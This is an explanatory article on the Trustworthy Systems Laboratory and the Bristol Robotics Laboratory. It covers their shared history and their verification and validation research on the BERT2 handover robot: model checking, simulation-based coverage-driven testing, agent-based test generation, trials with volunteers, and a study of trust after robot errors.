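# The Trustworthy Systems Laboratory and the Bristol Robotics Laboratory: joint research on robot safety and verification

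## What are the two laboratories, and how are they connected?

The Trustworthy Systems Laboratory (TSL) is a computer science research group at the University of Bristol. Its members study how engineers can show that computer systems, such as processors, programs and robots, deserve trust. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory (BRL) is a much larger robotics centre run jointly by the University of Bristol and the University of the West of England (UWE Bristol). Kerstin Eder, a professor of computer science at the University of Bristol, heads TSL and also leads BRL's research on verification and validation, the work of gaining confidence that a system is correct and fit for use. She and her colleagues at both laboratories have studied the safety of robots that hand objects to people, and later of driverless vehicles and robot swarms.

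### One robotics laboratory, two universities

The Bristol Robotics Laboratory (BRL) is a joint laboratory of the University of Bristol and UWE Bristol, housed on UWE's Frenchay Campus. It has more than 4,600 square metres of space and a community of over 450 academics, researchers and industry practitioners. Its *Core Staff* page lists two co-directors, Arthur Richards of Bristol and Lars Kunze of UWE Bristol. UWE treats the laboratory as one of its own research centres. UWE Bristol's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, part of its submission to the UK's 2021 national assessment of university research, lists BRL first among the four centres of its engineering department and describes it as a long-standing collaboration with Bristol. The University of Bristol's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)* for computer science describes BRL as an inter-university partnership.

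A computer scientist at the University of Bristol can therefore also be a member of BRL. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) lists Greg Chance and Abanoub Ghobrial under the University of Bristol and BRL. It lists Severin Lemaignan and Tony Pipe under BRL and UWE Bristol, which has no share in TSL. The University of Bristol also lists Chance and Ghobrial as TSL research staff, so they were members of both laboratories.

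Accounts of BRL's founding give either 2005 or 2006, and both dates are defensible. UWE had had a robotics group, the Intelligent Autonomous Systems laboratory, since 1992. In 2005 the two universities won £1 million of public infrastructure money with a joint bid, and the group took the name BRL. That year a University of Bristol press release, *UK’s largest robot labs to open in Bristol*, announced the partnership and plans for new premises at the Bristol Business Park in 2006, with over 50 researchers. Pipe, one of the founders, dates the laboratory from 2006. It later moved to its current building, where it held an official launch in May 2012.

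David May, a Bristol professor and chip designer who later joined TSL's core staff, was among those who welcomed the plan in 2005. He had led the architecture of the transputer, an early microcomputer for parallel processing. His support connects one of Bristol's chip specialists to BRL from the start, but it is hardly a founding link between the two laboratories, since TSL did not yet exist under that name.

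### When TSL took its name

TSL is in the Merchant Venturers Building on Woodland Road, close to the city centre and some miles from Frenchay. The University of Bristol describes three routes to confidence in a system: making the design simple enough to understand, making the system's decisions and use of resources visible, or verifying and validating it. Much of the group's work does not involve robots. The university's *Current research areas* for the group include energy-aware computing and hardware design, alongside test generation and verification and validation (V&V). The group is also small compared with BRL. In 2021 "Trustworthy Systems", with Eder as its champion, was one of four domains within a Bristol research group of 14 academics.

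The university calls TSL a new lab but gives no founding date, so the date has to be inferred from the affiliations Eder and her colleagues gave. The University of Bristol's *Energy Aware COmputing (EACO)* page places her and May in a Microelectronics Research Group in 2011. *Homepage of Kerstin I. Eder* still lists her as a member of the "micro" group in about 2015, when she already led the verification and validation theme at BRL. The 2015 and 2016 papers on the humanoid robot BERT2 list Bristol's Department of Computer Science and BRL. Eder's talk *Whole Systems Energy Transparency* cites work from March 2017, and its title slide lists "Design Automation and Verification, Microelectronics" next to BRL but does not mention TSL.

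The name Trustworthy Systems Laboratory (TSL) was in use by the winter of 2019 to 2020, when Chance and colleagues published their code under the account "TSL-UOB". That puts the change of name somewhere between 2017 and 2019. A speaker's biography in the University of Bristol's *Seminar Series* dates a collaboration with the "Trustworthy Systems Lab" to 2017, but it accompanied a talk in 2021 and may use the name current at the time. The microelectronics group looks like TSL's forerunner, given the overlap in people and subjects. Eder, who now heads TSL, led the early robot experiments and had her role at BRL before TSL existed, so those experiments are TSL's work only in a loose sense.

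### Eder, Pipe and what each side lacked

Eder worked on computer chips before she worked on robots. She grew up in Zwickau and Dresden, has lived in Bristol since 1995 and took a doctorate there in 1998 with a thesis on implementing a model of computation. She then verified complex chip designs at semiconductor companies and at firms that make chip-design software. From 2007 Bristol was the lead university for advanced verification methods in the academic network of Cadence, one of those software firms. Her move towards robots was visible by November 2011, when she applied for funding for a series of workshops on safe and trustworthy assistive robots. By October 2020 she was both head of TSL and lead of the BRL theme, according to the University of Bristol's *Multidisciplinary Bristol team receives £3m to investigate trustworthiness of future robots*.

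Tony Pipe was her main counterpart at UWE. He says he took a degree in electronic engineering at Warwick in 1979, spent eight years in industry and completed a doctorate in robotics at UWE in 1997. He was one of BRL's two deputy directors from 2006 until 2020. UWE Bristol records that he became a reader (a senior post below professor) in 2006 and was a full professor from 2010 to 2023. He is now emeritus, though BRL's staff page still lists him as a serving professor. He has worked for 30 years on the safety of robots that operate close to people, and he led UWE's part of Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, a publicly funded research project.

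Eder's group brought verification methods from chip design, where a mistake is expensive to correct once the chip has been made. Chance and colleagues put verification's share of the design effort at up to 70%, and the industry had developed automatic ways to generate tests and measure what they exercised. When a chip is tested, a program called a testbench supplies every input and checks every response. A robot that works beside a person must also respond to behaviour that no program controls, and BRL lists the unpredictability of people among the main challenges of its field. BRL had the robots, the space to run them and years of experience with human-robot interaction. Eder's group could have applied its methods to robot software without BRL, but it would have had no robot against which to check the results. Its methods also gave BRL a stronger answer to the question of how much testing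 is enough.

The University of Bristol's *Verification & Validation for Safety in Robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory* places TSL's research with real robots at BRL, under the theme Eder leads. It mentions no agreement between the two laboratories. The formal partnership is between the universities, and the documented link between TSL and BRL consists of shared members, grants and papers. Such a link depends heavily on particular people, which is one reason Eder's and Pipe's careers matter here.

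### Checking a model and testing the real thing

Verification means gaining confidence that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation means gaining confidence that the system does what is needed where people will use it. For example, suppose the specification for a push-button pedestrian crossing requires that traffic has a red light whenever the walk sign is on, and that the sign stays on for six seconds. An engineer who shows that the controller always does this has verified it. But if the council installs the crossing outside a care home where many residents need twelve seconds to cross, the controller fails validation, even though it still meets its specification.

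Model checking is one way to verify the crossing. The engineer first strips the controller down to a small mathematical model. The traffic light is green, amber or red, the walk sign is on or off, and a request from the button is either waiting or not, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. A few rules connect them:

- When a request is waiting, a green light turns amber and then red.
- If the light is red and a request is waiting, the walk sign comes on and the request clears.
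- After the walk sign goes off, traffic gets its green light back, unless somebody has pressed the button again.

A program called a model checker starts from a green light with no request and follows every step the rules allow, including a button press at any moment, until it finds no new combinations. Here it reaches seven of the twelve combinations, and the walk sign is off in all of those where the light is green or amber. The safety requirement therefore holds for every sequence of button presses, however long, which ordinary testing could not establish.

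The same search can find unexpected failures. Suppose the engineer adds a second requirement, that traffic must always get a green light eventually. The model checker finds that a pedestrian can hold the traffic at red for ever by pressing the button again each time the walk sign comes on. A tester who assumed that pedestrians behave sensibly might well miss this.

The proof applies only to the model, which leaves out the wiring, the clock and the controller's actual code, so it would not reveal a programmer's mistake in that code. Adding the missing detail soon requires too much computation. Ten such crossings along one road, modelled together, already have 12¹⁰ combinations, about 62 billion. Model checkers have techniques for handling large numbers of combinations, but somebody still has to decide what to leave out of the model.

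In simulation-based testing, the controller's real code runs in a simulated street where pedestrians walk at different speeds, hesitate or turn back, and the engineer watches for any breach of the requirements. Detail is easy to add, but the engineer cannot run every possible test. If the street has ten features with ten settings each, there are ten billion tests, which would take more than 300 years at one second per test. Ten thousand tests take less than three hours but cover only one combination in a million. If they all pass, the engineer knows a good deal about those ten thousand cases and can only hope that the rest are similar. Chance and colleagues conclude that, since nobody can simulate everything, the difficulty is choosing a small set of tests that gives the most confidence.

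Testing the finished system in the real world is even more realistic, but far slower. For driverless cars, Chance and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, and dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million miles gives roughly 275 million miles. One hundred cars driving day and night at about 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years, and a single death would lengthen the trial. If the software changed, it would be unclear how many of the miles already driven still counted.

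Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, expect a major portion of the tests for autonomous cars, trains and aircraft to run in simulation. They say the simulation must be a trustworthy replica of the real system and its surroundings. Otherwise, a regulator has no reason to give credit for the tests. Somebody therefore has to compare the simulated system with a real one.

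Each method makes up for a weakness in another. Model checking covers every case of a simplified model, simulation covers some cases of a more realistic one, and physical trials cover a handful of cases on the real system. According to the University of Bristol's *Verification & Validation* page for TSL, no single technique is enough for a whole system, and convincing evidence comes from combining proof, simulation and field testing. For a group of computer scientists, field testing was the hard part to arrange, and for robots it meant working at BRL.

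## How was a method for testing computer chips applied to the robot BERT2?

At BRL, Eder's group used BERT2, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms but no legs. By 2016 she and her colleagues had worked out a way to test the software it used to hand objects to people, and they took most of the method from chip design.

### A robot built for cooperation

BERT2 (Bristol Elumotion Robot Torso 2) is named after BRL and Elumotion, the engineering company that helped to design it. BRL built it as part of CHRIS (Cooperative Human Robot Interaction Systems), a European project that Chris Melhuish, then BRL's director, coordinated. The partners were four robotics groups and a group of developmental psychologists, who studied how young children cooperate, so that the engineers could give robots some of the same skills.

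CHRIS's *Second Year Project Summary*, covering the year to February 2010, describes three ways in which the partners wanted robots to be safe. A robot should move smoothly, a person should be able to predict and understand what it does, and its software should consider the possible outcomes of an action beforehand. For BERT2, the BRL team developed touch sensors for the hands and an arm controller meant to yield under force. They also looked for ways to distinguish the motor load caused by the arm's own movement from the load caused by a collision.

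BERT2 was still in development when Lenz, Skachek and colleagues presented it in *The BERT2 infrastructure* (2010), and still under construction when Lallée, Pattacini and colleagues described it in more detail in *Towards a Platform-Independent Cooperative Human Robot Interaction System* (2012). It had 18 motorised joints, seven in each arm and four in the hips and neck. Eight fixed infrared cameras tracked reflective markers on the objects in the room and on a garment that the person wore. A program called the EgoSphere stored the position and orientation of everything the cameras found, and other programs looked them up there. Bazo, Vaidyanathan and colleagues described the robot's face, which combined a plastic faceplate with an LCD display, in *Design and testing of a hybrid expressive face for a humanoid robot* (2010). The designers paid particular attention to gaze because people use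 it to communicate, and gaze later became one of the conditions for the robot to let go of an object.

Eder's first joint paper with BERT2's developers, *Towards safe human-robot interaction* (Grigore, Eder and colleagues, 2011), argued that an assistive robot must be shown to be both useful and safe before it could pass product certification. It described an environment for investigating safety properties, which hold if something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which hold if something good eventually happens. An assistive robot needs both, because one that never let go of anything would never drop a hot drink on anyone but would be no use as an assistant.

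### Trustworthy Robotic Assistants

A larger project, Trustworthy Robotic Assistants (also known as RoboSafe), followed in 2013. It had £1.2 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *New EPSRC Funded £1.2 Million Assignment on Human-Robot Interaction* (2013). The project's website, RoboSafe, gives March 2013 as the start. The University of Hertfordshire's *Trustworthy Robotic Assistants* dates the university's £375,541 share from December 2012 to May 2016.

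*Can You Trust Your Robotic Assistant?*, by Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues, lists the numbers of the four grants that funded the work. The papers from BRL acknowledge two of these grants, which is consistent with separate awards to the University of Bristol and UWE Bristol. The other partners were the universities of Liverpool and Hertfordshire, a trade association for automation and robotics, and the company RU Robots.

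The team planned to combine formal verification (mathematical analysis of a model, which includes model checking), simulation-based testing and evaluation by users. Liverpool specialised in formal verification and BRL in simulation, though the BRL researchers also built models and ran a model checker on them, mainly to produce tests. Hertfordshire handled the user evaluation. Kerstin Dautenhahn, who led its team, told PoliticsHome in *Would you trust a robot* that her group would study home companion robots in its Robot House, where it could observe them in a realistic setting.

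### When should the robot let go?

For their test case the BRL researchers chose a moment in a larger job, in which BERT2 and a person assemble a table together. The handover goes as follows:

1. The person signals BERT2 to start.
2. BERT2 picks up an object, holds it out near the person and signals that it is ready.
3. The person takes hold of the object, looks at it and signals readiness in turn.
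4. The software reads three sensors. Pressure indicates whether the person is holding the object too, location whether the person's hand is close to it, and gaze whether the person's head is turned towards it.
5. If all three readings are right, BERT2 opens its gripper. If any of them is wrong, it keeps hold.

Three yes-or-no readings have eight possible combinations, and only one permits release. The robot also gives up if it waits too long for a signal or a reading, and the person may look away or leave at any point.

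Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, wrote this behaviour as 209 statements of Python code. Dejanira Araiza-Illan and David Western worked at the University of Bristol and BRL, and Pipe and Eder were their co-authors. They drew up five requirements from an international safety standard for personal care robots and from the 2011 paper on BERT2:

1. If gaze, pressure and location are all right, the robot releases the object.
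2. If any of them is wrong, it does not.
3. It decides within a time limit.
4. It always ends by releasing the object, refusing to release it or timing out.
5. It does not close its gripper when the person is too close.

### One test, from script to verdict

Coverage-driven verification (CDV) is a method for testing chip designs in which engineers measure what their tests have exercised and direct new tests at what they missed. Araiza-Illan and colleagues thought it would suit robots because a robot's software consists of many programs that work at the same time, as the blocks of a chip do, and exchange messages. The method needs a testbench with a test generator, a driver, a checker and a coverage collector.

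The test generator writes a script for the simulated person. In one example from the 2015 paper, the person starts the robot, waits two seconds, waits for the robot's signal, answers that they are ready, and then has the right gaze, pressure and hand location. "The right gaze" is too vague to simulate, so the generator picks numbers at random from ranges that count as looking at the object. For example, it might pick a head angle of 30 from a range of 15 to 40.

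The driver turns the script into events. It sends the start signal to BERT2's code, moves the simulated head and hand, and supplies the sensor readings. All this happens in Gazebo, a program that simulates physical objects in three dimensions. The robot's real control code works out its response as it would on the robot.

Meanwhile the checker checks for breaches. It consists of small programs called assertion monitors, one for each requirement. When BERT2's code calls the command to close the gripper, the monitor for requirement 5 looks up the position of the person's hand and records a failure if that hand is within five centimetres of the robot's. Later the three sensor readings all come back right, which triggers the monitor for requirement 1 to record a pass if the code releases the object within three seconds.

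The coverage collector records which monitors the test triggered and which statements of the code it ran. This test would trigger the monitor for requirement 1 but not the one for requirement 2, which needs a wrong reading, so the engineers would need at least one more test. A set of tests that triggers every monitor has full requirements coverage, but a requirement that held in one test may still fail in another. Coverage is more useful for finding monitors that never ran, because the engineers have no evidence about those requirements.

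### Random people and cooperative people

Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared three ways of writing the scripts. They generated 100 by stringing together the person's possible actions at random. Another 100 were also random but had to begin with the steps that start the robot. The last four came from a model.

To write those four, the researchers described the handover as a set of six small automata, diagrams of states and the steps between them, and gave it to a model checker called UPPAAL. For requirement 1 they asked about this property:

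E<> (gaze right ∧ pressure right ∧ location right ∧ object released)

The symbol E<> means that at least one run of the model reaches such a state, and ∧ means "and". UPPAAL produces an example of such a run. The researchers removed the robot's steps from the run, leaving a script for the person. This is a good way to make a test, but it doesn't prove that the robot meets the requirement. The robot should release the object every time the readings are right, whereas the property holds if the robot can do so once.

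The table gives the number of tests that triggered each monitor.

| Requirement | 100 random tests | 100 constrained tests | 4 model-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release if all readings are right | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2. Keep hold if any reading is wrong | 33 | 87 | 1 |
| 3. Decide in time | 33 | 87 | 4 |
| 4. Release, refuse or time out | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| 5. Keep the gripper open near the person | 46 | 93 | 4 |

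No monitor recorded a failure, but the 200 random and constrained tests never triggered requirement 1, so they never ran the code that opens the gripper to release the object. These tests therefore provided no evidence that BERT2 could hand anything over.

BERT2 reached a decision in 87 of the constrained tests. If each of the three readings had been right half the time, independently of the others, all three would have been right in about 11 of those tests, so bad luck does not explain the result. A better explanation is that the person has to do several particular things in time for the robot's decision, and most scripts of random actions leave some of them out. The group's next study fits this explanation. In 100 new random tests, the robot reached a decision in 33. All three readings were wrong in 25 of those, and only one was right in the other eight.

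The random tests did find a problem that the model-based ones missed. In two of them, the person started BERT2 so late that the simulation ended before the monitor for requirement 4 could produce a result. The same happened in two constrained tests, although the constraint was supposed to start the robot at once. The fault was in the testbench, not the robot, and the researchers could run the simulation for longer, change the monitor or dismiss such cases as trivial. The model could not have produced this case because it only represented a person who followed the protocol. Tests derived from a model leave out anything the engineers failed to imagine when they built it. Random scripts do not have this limit, but they seldom complete a task that requires many steps in the right order.

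Comparing four tests with 200 also understates the effort behind the model, because someone first had to build it and write the properties. The simulation had large gaps too. Its sensors were perfect, so BERT2 never mistook a glance past the object for a look at it. The simulated person was only a head and a hand, and the monitor for requirement 5 ignored the head, so a robot that closed its gripper on someone's forearm or hair would have passed. Tests with real people and the real robot were done separately.

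### Speed limits and a collision

The same four researchers soon repeated the experiment with more requirements in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2016). They added rules about speed and collisions, including a limit of 250 millimetres per second on the robot's hand. They wrote four versions of this limit: one that always applied, one that applied within ten centimetres of the person, one for any collision, and one only for collisions with the person. They again ran 100 random tests, 100 constrained tests and four model-based tests.

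BERT2's hand broke the speed limit in all 204 tests, both at the start of the handover and when it picked up the object. In two of the random tests, the gripper closed with the person's hand too near. In one of the four model-based tests, the robot hit the simulated person while its hand was over the speed limit, which Araiza-Illan and colleagues called an important safety violation. They suggested building explicit speed limits into the robot's movements.

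The code was almost the same as in the first experiment, which had ended without any failures. The hand may well have been just as fast then, but no monitor measured its speed. Coverage figures cannot reveal this kind of gap because they count only written requirements.

The study also measured how many situations the tests covered. The researchers listed 11 things the person might do, such as never starting the robot, leaving halfway or producing any of the eight combinations of readings. They paired each with three outcomes: the robot releases the object, refuses or times out. Of the 33 pairs, 13 should be impossible if the code is correct, such as a release when the gaze is wrong. One hundred random tests reached only seven of the other 20 pairs. The person never started the robot in 55 of the tests.

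The researchers then used model-based tests to target the gaps in coverage. A batch of 160 left most of the timeouts uncovered, so they shortened the time limits and ran 180 more. In total, the 440 tests covered all 20 pairs. In this CDV feedback loop, a person read the results and decided what to try next.

### Simulated people with beliefs and goals

Writing logical properties for a model checker takes skill, and the automata were much simpler than the code they represented. In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (2016), Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder instead used belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents as models. These are programs that select actions based on stored information about the world and a set of goals. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human reasoning.

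In the longer version of the task, a person asked BERT2 for four table legs, one at a time, and the robot decided on each handover separately. The sensors could also be wrong, for example when a leg wobbled in the robot's hand or something blocked the view. The researchers wrote agents for the person and the robot's code, and another agent that controlled them by giving them beliefs. One set of beliefs might make the person ask for two legs, look away from the first and get bored before the second. The researchers ran the agents together, recorded their actions and turned the record into a script for the full simulation.

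There were 38 possible beliefs: four for the number of legs, two for being bored or not, and 32 for the eight combinations of readings on each of four legs. That allows 2³⁸ sets, about 275 billion. The researchers tried three ways of choosing among them. They picked 130 sets by hand, which gave 138 tests, and drew 100 at random. For a further 134 they used Q-learning, a form of machine learning that works by trial and reward. The program built up sets one belief at a time and kept a score for each choice, which it updated after every run of the agents:

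Q(p, b) ← (1 − α) Q(p, b) + α [r + γ max Q(p′, b′)]

Here Q(p, b) is the estimated value of adding belief b after the agents have carried out plan p. The reward r was +100 when the run covered as many of the agents' plans as possible and −100 when it covered too few. The last term is the value of the best choice available at the next step, which had little weight because γ was only 0.1. The learning rate α shrank over time so that the estimates would settle, which took about 300 runs and three hours. As a baseline, the researchers ran 100 tests made of random actions, without agents.

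The hand-picked sets were the best at completing handovers. They triggered the release requirement in 91 of 138 tests, compared with 24 of 134 for the learned sets, 7 of 100 for the random sets and 1 of 100 for the baseline. They also produced the only failure of that requirement, when BERT2 released a leg too slowly. The baseline tests more often exposed the danger of crushing a hand. BERT2 closed its gripper too near the person in 20 of the 100 baseline tests, compared with 8 to 10% of the tests from each set of agents. This is probably because a simulated person who ignores the protocol is more likely to have a hand in the wrong place.

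Araiza-Illan and colleagues concluded that the learning method clearly outperformed existing ones in coverage, variety and automation. The case for automation is strong, since the program needed little guidance and still produced varied tests that ran as much of the code as the hand-picked ones. The method was not clearly better at finding faults. BERT2 kept within its speed limit in every test this time, but the limit now applied to the joints (0.25 radians per second) rather than the hand, so this does not show that the earlier problem had gone.

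The same year, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) made a direct comparison with the older models in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*. They ran 160 tests of the table task from each of three sources: random actions, automata with a model checker, and BDI agents. The number of tests in which BERT2 broke a requirement varied greatly with the source.

| Requirement | Random actions | Automata | BDI agents |
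|---|---|---|---|
| Decide within the time limit | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep hold if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep the gripper open near the person's hand | 31 | 2 | 4 |

The researchers judged the agents most effective because only they exposed failures of all four requirements. That difference depends on two tests out of 160, and the researchers traced the failures in those tests to BERT2 taking too long over its decision. The automata had exposed the same fault more often, but as failures of other requirements. The agents more clearly saved time. Building them took about 6 hours, compared with 10.5 for the automata, and each test took five seconds to generate, while the model checker sometimes needed more than half a minute.

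The same paper included a second robot, a commercial model called TIAGo, which fetched food and checked the taps in a simulated flat with a small dog. Here the three sources did about equally well, with 50 tests each. TIAGo fell over whenever it hit the dog and could not get up, so a clever script often did not reach its later steps.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues acknowledged that they needed larger programs and richer tasks to confirm their results, because the code for each robot was only about 265 lines long. They had also computed every test before the simulation began. They expected to need tests that respond to the robot during the run if it learns and changes its behaviour.

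## What did tests with people and the real robot show?

BERT2 completed 88 of 100 handovers to volunteers at BRL. A mathematical model had predicted almost no failures and a simulation had predicted 20, so the researchers had to work out why the three results differed. In *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) turned this comparison into a method they call corroborative V&V. Engineers check the same requirement by model checking, simulation and experiment. If the results disagree, they look for a mistake in their model of the robot, their reading of the requirement or the tools, then correct it and try again.

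Matt Webster, Clare Dixon and Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool carried out the study with Western, Araiza-Illan, Eder and Pipe. The trials were over by August 2016, when *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western et al., 2016) reported them under an earlier name for the method.

### Three answers to one question

The researchers wanted to know what share of handovers BERT2 would complete. They set targets of 95% for a hypothetical factory and 60% for a research laboratory, where it is enough to show that a system works most of the time. They chose a percentage because the answer to a yes-or-no question can be "yes" for two models that still differ a great deal. Throughout, they assumed that the person knew the robot and wanted the handover to succeed.

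The researchers modelled the handover in PRISM, a model checker that calculates how probable an outcome is. Nobody had measured the reliability of BERT2's sensors, so they guessed that each sensor would be right 95% of the time. PRISM calculated a 99.9995% chance of a successful handover.

In simulation, the object sometimes slipped from the robot's hand as the robot picked it up or carried it, a kind of failure that the model left out. The existing assertion monitor would have missed these cases because it started only when all three sensor readings were right. The researchers rewrote it to start when the robot grasped the object, and BERT2 then completed 80 of 100 simulated handovers.

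Before bringing in volunteers, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times. Its grip failed three times, so the simulation had overestimated how often it would fail.

Ten adults then took part. Eight of them worked or studied in robotics: four postdoctoral researchers, three postgraduate students and an entrepreneur. Each person practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, which took between three and six attempts, and then did ten trials. The robot started each trial in a random pose. The researchers traced the 12 failures to three causes:

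- In two trials, BERT2's grip failed.
- In seven, the pressure sensing did not register the person's pull, because the person pulled more gently than usual.
- In three, the motion-tracking cameras briefly lost the object and placed it somewhere else, so the person's hand did not seem to be on it.

In 10 of the 12 failures, BERT2 held on to an object that the person was ready to take. This would slow down a factory, but it is less dangerous than letting go too early.

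A standard 95% confidence interval for 88 successes in 100 trials runs from about 80% to 93%, between the two targets. This assumes that the trials were independent, but seven of the 12 failures happened with two of the ten people, one of them a postdoctoral roboticist. Treating the ten people's scores as the sample widens the interval to roughly 78% to 98%. BERT2 clearly met the 60% target. It missed the 95% target in these trials and would probably miss it again, but ten people are too few to be sure.

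The tests also included too few people without robotics experience to show how newcomers would perform. The two who took part completed 16 of their 20 handovers, compared with 72 of 80 for the others. Webster and colleagues found no significant effect of experience, but with two newcomers they could have detected only a very large one.

### Correcting the simulator and the model

The researchers adjusted the simulator first, replacing default values for the object's inertia and the robot's joints with realistic ones, which made the simulated grip more secure. They also made the simulated cameras misplace the object in 3.1% of readings. To reproduce the pressure failures, they lowered the simulated person's weakest pull from 5 newtons (about the weight of 500 grams) to 1 newton (about 100 grams), a value they found by trial and error. BERT2 then completed 439 of 500 simulated handovers, or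 87.8%.

The model was harder to correct, because PRISM still gave a success rate of almost 100% after the researchers replaced their guesses with the failure rates from the trials. The modelled robot kept reading its sensors until all three were right or 100 seconds had passed. A sensor that misses 7% of readings will miss two in a row only 0.5% of the time, so with enough attempts it almost always succeeds. But 7% was the share of handovers in which the real sensing had failed, and the model applied it to each reading, which gave BERT2 many more chances to succeed than it should have had.

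The researchers changed the model so that it read each sensor only once per handover, which brought the success rate down to 90.0%. Adding the 2% rate of grip failures reduced it to 88.2%. Finally they added a software crash that had occurred once in the 500 simulated runs, and the result was 88.0%. Because the modelled person always cooperates, the whole calculation comes down to one line:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

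The first two factors are the chances that the pressure and location sensing work. Their denominator is 98 because the grip failed in the other two trials before the sensors mattered. The gaze sensing never failed in the trials, so it has no factor. The last two factors are the chances that the grip holds and that the software does not crash.

### Is the agreement evidence?

Much of the agreement between the three final figures, 88.0%, 87.8% and 88%, comes from how they were produced, so they don't strongly confirm one another. The model multiplies success rates from the trials, so its result was almost bound to match the trials' overall result. The last step, from 88.2% to 88.0%, improved the match by accident, since the crash never happened in the trials with people. The researchers had also tuned the simulator until its failures resembled the real ones. A stronger test would have been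 to predict the success rate for a new group of volunteers and then measure it.

Webster and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that the experiments alone would have given a similar success rate, and that the close match makes the simulator look more accurate than it is. The simulated pressure sensing failed slightly too rarely (6.5% against 7.1%) and the location sensing slightly too often (4.2% against 3.1%), so the errors partly cancelled out. They also warn that failure rates from one set of conditions may not hold in others, and that full agreement will often be impossible in practice.

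They argue that the method is useful because comparing the results exposes mistakes and leads engineers to explain them. The study supports this well, since the disagreements were more informative than the final agreement. An engineer who relied on the first model would have approved BERT2 for the factory, even with better sensor data, because the repeated readings hid the sensor failures. The first simulation had the opposite fault and would have led the engineer to blame the robot's grip, when the sensing caused most of the real failures.

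The order of the work also saved effort. PRISM took less than a minute to build the final model and check it for the success rate, while each simulated test took 69 seconds and each real trial needed a volunteer. The quicker methods revealed the grip problem early enough for the researchers to measure it without volunteers.

Others can check the work because Webster, Dixon and Fisher (2018) published the model's code, and Western, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019) published the recordings from the simulations and trials. Both have the same title as the main study.

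### A crash, a speeding arm and an untested danger

The researchers also checked seven other requirements, without trying to make the methods agree. The table gives the number of tests BERT2 passed out of those that produced a verdict, and the probability PRISM calculated.

| Requirement | Trials with people | Simulation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hold if the person is not ready | no verdicts | 53 of 53 | 100% |
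| Release if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| Decide in time | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 100% |
| Release, refuse or time out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 99.8% |
| Keep the gripper open near the person | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | not modelled |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | not modelled |
| Keep the hand under 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | no verdicts | not modelled |

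The crash appeared only in simulation. BERT2's control program timed out while trying to reach the software that plans the arm's movements, and it had no instructions for handling a timeout. If the real robot crashed once in 500 handovers, 100 trials would have about an 82% chance of showing no crash. Webster and colleagues accept that the crash may happen only in simulation, where the computer has a different workload, but they treated it as real to be cautious.

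BERT2 sometimes moved too fast in the trials, as it had in the group's earlier simulations. It broke the speed restriction in 20 of 98 trials, while resetting its arm at the start. (The paper's text gives 78 violations, but its table lists 78 passes and 20 failures.) The researchers recommended a speed limit for the reset. They measured speed and distance with the robot's own sensing systems, but note that a real safety assessment should use independent ones.

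Real people also came closer to the robot than the simulated person did. The rule about speed within ten centimetres applied in 90 trials but in none of the 500 simulated runs, so only the trials provided evidence about it.

The most serious gap concerns the first requirement in the table. All ten volunteers tried to succeed, and the researchers judged them ready in every trial, so the trials could not show whether BERT2 would wrongly release an object to someone who was not ready. The 53 passes in simulation do not fill this gap. The simulated person was ready in all 500 runs, but the monitor counted the person as ready only when the sensor readings were right. The passes match the 53 sensor errors in those runs (32 in pressure and 21 in location), so they show that the program kept hold of the object when its sensors indicated that it should.

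The model's 100% is no better as evidence about the real sensors. The researchers set the rate of false "ready" readings to zero because none had occurred in the trials, but the people in those trials were always ready, so none could have occurred. Nobody had measured how often BERT2 would mistake an inattentive person for an attentive one, which is the number that matters most for safety. A few trials in which volunteers looked away or took their hands off the object would have given a first estimate.

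Webster and colleagues chose a simple task so that they could explain every step. Scaling the method beyond narrowly defined tasks is still an open problem, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report to which Dixon and Fisher contributed.

### What happens when BERT2 drops an egg?

In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) used the same robot at BRL to study how people react to a robot's failures, which a success rate does not measure. According to the University of Bristol's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016), Adriana Hamacher conceived the study as part of a master's degree at University College London, and Eder was a co-supervisor. Pipe was also an author.

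The participants made a pretend omelette while BERT2 handed them polystyrene eggs and a container of salt. Each person worked with three versions of the robot, in varying order, and then chose one for a job as a kitchen assistant. Version A was silent and dropped nothing. Version B was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing it over. Version C dropped an egg too, but it apologised, looked sad and said it would try something different. It also asked whether the person was ready before each handover.

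Hamacher and colleagues recruited 23 people aged 22 to 72 and analysed the results for 21 of them. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | A: silent, no mistake | B: silent, drops an egg | C: talks, drops an egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose it | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Trust | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| Satisfaction | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
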